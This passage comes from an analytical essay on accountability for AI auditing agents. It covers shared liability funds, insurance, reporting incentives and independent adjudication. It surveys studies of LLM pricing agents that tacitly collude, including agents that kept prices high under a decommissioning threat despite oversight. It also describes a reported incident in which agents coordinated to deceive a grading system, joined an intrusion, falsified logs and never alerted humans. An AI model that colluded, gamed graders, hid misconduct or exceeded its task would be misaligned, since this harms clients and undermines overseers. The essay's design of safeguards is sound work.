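Whatever the association doesn't pay out stays in the fund, so the reserve isn't an annual cost. A group of 400 protects clients much more cheaply than a group of ten, but a member has little reason to spend a day checking a rival's work when its own share of the savings is $500. This is the same free riding that weakens a shared reputation in a large group.

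The association could get some of both advantages by dividing 400 members into ten circles of forty. The circle whose member did the bad audit would pay the first $100,000, and all 400 members would share the rest. One payout would cost each member of that circle $2,750, which might be enough to make them inspect one another. Reserves would be about $22,750 per member, less than a separate group of forty would need.

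These figures would be far too low if many members failed at once. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may share its blind spots. Suppose 300 of the 400 members use the same model, and thieves discover a kind of fault it tends to miss. A hundred claims in a month would cost $20 million, but the fund in the table would have only $6.2 million. The association could limit how many members rely on any one model, even the most honest one.

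Equal contributions would also make careful operators pay for careless ones, and the careful ones might leave. The association could charge more for agents whose models cheat often in tests, or whose own audits have failed inspections. It shouldn't charge much extra for a short record, or newcomers couldn't afford to join.

### Insurance in place of a group

An insurance company could do much of this without bringing competitors together. It can spread its risks over thousands of customers in different trades, so it would need less money from each auditor than a group of forty would. It can set standards by refusing to cover operators that don't keep logs, and it can charge more for riskier models. A purchasing agent could ask for proof of insurance. Operators would also have fewer chances to agree on prices than in an association's meetings.

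But insurers price their policies from past claims, and agents have produced few claims so far. METR's 44 incidents would be very little data for pricing insurance on security audits. Liability policies also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a client might get nothing if the auditor's operator had stolen from it. Auditors could divide the risks as lawyers do, with insurance for mistakes and a common fund for theft.

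The larger difference is that insured operators have little reason to watch one another. If a bad audit raises only the careless operator's premium, its competitors lose nothing and may gain its clients. An insurer can send its own inspectors, but they may miss shortcuts that a rival auditor would notice. The American nuclear industry combines the two approaches. Staff inspect one another's plants, and the industry's insurer uses the ratings to set premiums.

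The association could do something similar by buying one policy for all forty members and paying the first $50,000 of each claim itself. The reserve would fall from $30,000 to $7,500 per member. Each member would also pay a premium of at least $7,500 a year, the average cost of the insurer's share of the claims. A bad audit would still cost every member $1,250, and more if the insurer raised the premium the next year, so members would have some reason to inspect one another.

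Both insurers and associations need to know whose agent did what. *Law at the Speed of AI* considers a law that would make operators pay for all the harm their agents cause, even if the operators had not been careless. Operators might then stop using agents unless they could manage that risk, for example by insuring it. Insurers might be especially reluctant to cover an operator with no track record. An association could give an insurer a reason to accept such an operator by testing its agent and agreeing to pay the first $50,000 of any claim.

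## Would groups of agents collude against outsiders?

An association whose members deal honestly with one another can still harm outsiders. Its members might overcharge clients, hide one another's bad audits, or pursue an aim that none of their operators chose. These dangers have different causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For example, letting members read all of one another's records makes bad audits harder to hide, but it also helps members who are overcharging clients notice who is charging less.

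### Why nobody cuts the price

Suppose two auditors serve the same clients. If they compete, each earns 10 a period, and if both charge a high price, each earns 15. An auditor that undercuts the other earns 25 until the other responds, after which both earn 10. If the other responds after one period, the undercutter gains 10 once and loses 5 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later losses have a present value of 95, so neither auditor cuts its price. Each only has to see the other's prices and expect to keep competing with it, so they can keep prices high without an agreement.

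Undercutting would be profitable if the other auditor took eight periods to notice. It would also be profitable if nine or more auditors shared the same total profits, because each would have less to lose. So forty auditors who only watched one another would probably not keep prices high for long.

An association could help its members keep prices up. It could collect and share their prices, so that everyone noticed a cut at once, and threaten to expel whoever made it. The Virginia State Bar's threat of discipline held lawyers to a list of minimum fees in much the same way. The powers an association needs to punish careless auditors would work equally well against auditors who charge less.

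### Two pricing agents that never spoke

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being told to. In each run, two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents couldn't message each other and weren't told that their competitor was a computer.

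The agents regularly set prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. Agents told to avoid anything that "undermined profitability" earned combined profits close to a monopolist's. Agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged less, although the agents without the reminder also knew this when the researchers asked them. An operator could therefore raise its agent's prices considerably through a small, innocent change in wording.

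The agents' plans contained 239 sentences about price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent choose its prices again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with the much more capable GPT-5.2.

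Fish and colleagues found high prices even when demand for the two products was unequal or the firms used different kinds of pricing agent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested other differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that plan for the long term | 22% |
| One that plans for the long term and one that doesn't | 10% |
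| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Two with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three that plan for the long term | 36% |
| Four that plan for the long term | 11% |
| Five that plan for the long term | 3% |

A seller that can't see its rival's past prices has trouble telling when to retaliate, which probably explains the low figure for unequal access. Differences in model size had almost no effect because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

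### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Sellers may charge high prices even if they wouldn't punish a rival for cutting its price. Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to lower its price for one period, and comparing the other seller's prices in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63, a rival that cared only about its current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 percent of that cut. A rival that matches the full cut gives up some current profit and can make the cut unprofitable for the seller that started it.

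Tran and Yu tested nine pricing agents that they had prompted but not trained, and only one punished rivals' price cuts. That agent, GPT-5.2 using Fish and colleagues' instructions, matched the cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Some of the other agents charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. When the researchers changed the currency unit, these agents' prices moved relative to the competitive level, which suggests that they favored particular numbers.

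Tran and Yu also trained a small model to set prices. When it practised against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its own price high but never learned to punish undercutting. When it practised against a rival that undercut it, in four of nine training runs it learned to defend the high price by matching the cuts. Two copies of either version could earn nearly as much as a cartel.

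Clients overpay in both cases, and Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them. But the reasoning affects the remedy. A cheaper newcomer can take the clients if nobody punishes price cuts. If established sellers match every cut, the newcomer gains little and may not enter.

### Giving sellers a way to talk

None of these pricing agents belonged to a group, so an association isn't necessary for high prices. But an association might make high prices more likely by giving its members a way to talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five selling agents and five buying agents traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the competitive price was $90. When sellers could message one another, they tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher,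 more similar prices. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but this difference is uncertain, and the sellers who could message one another earned less in total.

Pressure to make money had a much clearer effect. Some sellers received a message, supposedly from their chief executive, threatening to decommission them if they didn't keep healthy profit margins. Their average price was $96.26. In another version, an overseer also read the sellers' messages, and they knew they could lose their trading licences for colluding. The average price was still $96.16, although the same oversight without the pressure had brought it down to $86.24. An association could forbid its members' agents to discuss prices, but the ban might well fail if operators demanded high margins, so the penalty should fall on the operator.

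Talking may also let sellers reach a high price sooner. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which three sellers all reached a price of 15 by the tenth turn. In another, the sellers agreed on 15 in their first messages and wrote openly about working together to avoid price wars.

Members could also avoid competing by dividing up the market instead of fixing a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents did this when they chose how much to sell of several products. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the set-up. According to that paper, there were two firms and two products, the agents couldn't message each other, and costs could differ. Because of the possible difference in costs, some specialisation might have made sense even without collusion. Similarly, auditors who leave one another's clients alone would be hard to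 catch, because an auditor may honestly prefer the kind of program it knows best.

### Report a colleague or keep quiet?

A collective sanction gives members a reason to prevent misconduct, but also a reason to hide it once the damage is done. Suppose a member of the forty-operator association discovers that a colleague skipped half the code in an audit and has no money to cover a claim. If thieves exploit a fault in that code and the client wins $200,000, each member owes about $5,000. If nobody has exploited the fault yet, the association can repeat the audit for $20,000, or $500 a member.

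Suppose that if the member says nothing, there is a one-in-four chance that the association will eventually have to pay the $200,000.

| When the member finds out | Cost to the member of reporting | Expected cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | $500 | $1,250 |
| After a theft that the client hasn't traced to the audit | $5,000 | $1,250 |

The shared penalty encourages the member to speak up before a theft but to stay silent after one. If only the careless operator were penalized, the member would lose nothing by reporting, but it would also have had little reason to look at a colleague's work.

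The association could encourage reporting by waiving the reporting member's $5,000 share, which would cost the other members less than $150 each. Unlike a cash reward, the waiver would give nobody a reason to invent a bad audit, because a member that owes nothing gains nothing from it. A member might still falsely accuse a competitor to get rid of it, so the association would need something like Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores. An operator that reports its own bad audit before a theft could pay for a new audit and keep its membership.

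Members may also keep quiet because their colleagues want them to, as some of Chen's agents did when their group excused cheating. The association's staff would be tempted to keep quiet too, since admitting fault costs the fund $200,000 and saying nothing costs it $50,000 on average. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the association, who can keep the reporter's name secret and privately refund the reporter's share.

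### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Reviewers can also let bad work through unintentionally. Suppose each reviewing agent misses one fault in five. If three reviewers make unrelated mistakes, all three will miss less than 1 percent of faults. But if all three run on one model, and three quarters of its misses are faults of a kind it never notices, all three will miss about 15 percent.

This could ruin the test in the payments company's case, where the panel had agents from five other members audit the same code. If all five had run on the same model as the accused auditor, they might all have missed the flaw too, and the panel would have excused a bad audit.

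AI reviewers may be too lenient as well. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 records of agents involved in the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The reviewing agents often accepted the viewpoint of the agent under review. One failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had another agent check that review, it suggested that the review might have made the conduct sound too serious.

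About 95 percent of the agents in the incident ran on a different OpenAI model than the reviewers did, so the reviewers' leniency isn't clear evidence that a model is lenient with its own copies. They might have been just as lenient with agents from another company. Either way, agreement between several such reviewers would be worth little.

Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Each reviewer would record its opinion before seeing anyone else's. The association could easily choose such reviewers if it already kept a list of the models its members use. Mixing models is a less dependable way to lower prices, since Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers using a mixture of models didn't always collude less than sellers using a single model.

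### An aim that nobody assigned

Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents began to communicate in July 2026. Many had been given tasks in a cybersecurity test that they could not complete in the permitted way. While looking for a way to cheat, they found one another and began working together to deceive the system they believed would grade them. About 700 agents then joined the intrusion into Hugging Face. METR concluded that the intrusion was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked.

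In some ways the agents were a well-disciplined group. They took responsibility for particular jobs, asked others to wait, and respected some vetoes. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, they began signing messages so that others could check who had written them. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest, and METR noticed no free riding. An association would want its members to behave this way, but these agents did so for a purpose their operator would have forbidden.

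Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the shared message board before the intrusion began, more than 90 percent took part. METR searched the records and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some agents raised their concerns with the other agents on the board. A member of an association might likewise report a problem only to the association, even if the association had caused it.

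But the message board was not an accountable group, because nobody controlled who joined and nobody lost a deposit or a client when an agent misbehaved. One company ran all the agents, most of them on a single research model, and many of the agents had the same reason to cheat. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to help. Members of an auditors' association would work for competing operators. Those operators would have money at stake, and so good reason to stop their agents from joining such a project if they knew about it. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise around an aim their operator never set, but it is little evidence of how often they would do so if separate operators had to pay for the damage.

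It also shows a weakness in relying on records. The agents expected the grading system to read the records of their actions, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify them. About 7 percent of the records contained false entries, although those METR found were all small, easily spotted tests. A digital fingerprint wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start, so the association should require the operator to keep the log on a system that the auditing agent can't alter.

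### Open logs and private prices

Törnberg warns that transparency can help hold agents to account but can also help them coordinate without permission. An association should therefore decide separately what members may see about one another's work and about one another's business.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that pricing outcomes depend heavily on what agents see and how they choose prices. Agents that saw a full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high, even in a market where the cheaper seller won every sale. Other agents received summaries of their own profits and, once every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each possible price. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differed in several ways, so information may not explain the whole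 effect, but Keppo and colleagues' result for unequal access also suggests that information matters.

Hiding rivals' prices from agents doesn't always bring prices down to cost. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that couldn't. The first sometimes kept its price high while the other learned to charge just enough less to win sales, so both prices could stay above cost.

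A sensible rule for the auditors' association would let inspectors see code and logs but not fees, bids or client lists. Members could send quotes privately to each client. Human clients would find prices harder to compare, but a purchasing agent could collect forty quotes in seconds. The association could still publish its disciplinary decisions and each member's rate of failed audits, which would help clients without revealing to members who had cut prices.

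### Rivals, penalties and warnings

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in Fish and colleagues' market with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. Without a remedy, agents with the profit-focused instructions set prices 57 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 percent. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, based on how much and for how long they had overcharged, reduced it to 8 percent, although the agents never learned the formula.

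Adding a third seller lowered prices the most. It set its prices at random around the old competitive level rather than trying to undercut anyone, yet the other two ended up charging less than the competitive price for a three-seller market. Garra ran each version only seven times with each set of instructions and used one model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the ranking makes sense, and it supports letting auditors outside the association compete for the same clients.

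Rival associations would also help prevent collusion, as long as none of them set prices for its members. If three associations each chose a single price, clients would in effect face three sellers, the number that produced the highest prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. With each auditor setting its own price, all forty would have to avoid undercutting one another to keep prices high. Each association would also have a reason to look for failures its rivals had hidden, because proof of a cover-up could win it clients.

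### An outsider with a right to look

A rival's accusations need a neutral judge, and METR's investigation of OpenAI shows how much an outsider can find out. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But OpenAI chose the range of dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

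An adjudicator that depended on the association's invitation would have the same worry. The membership contract should therefore give the adjudicator a permanent right to see members' records and to publish its findings, leaving out only clients' private information. The Decoder reports that METR has urged AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. An association could make both a condition of membership.

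The adjudicator could also use Tran and Yu's test to look for price fixing. It would run copies of several members' pricing agents in a simulated market, make one of them cut its price, and watch how the others responded. It would need the exact instructions each operator used, because Fish and colleagues found that a few words could change prices substantially. An operator might hand over a milder version of its agent, so the adjudicator should check that the copy's prices match those the operator has charged its clients.
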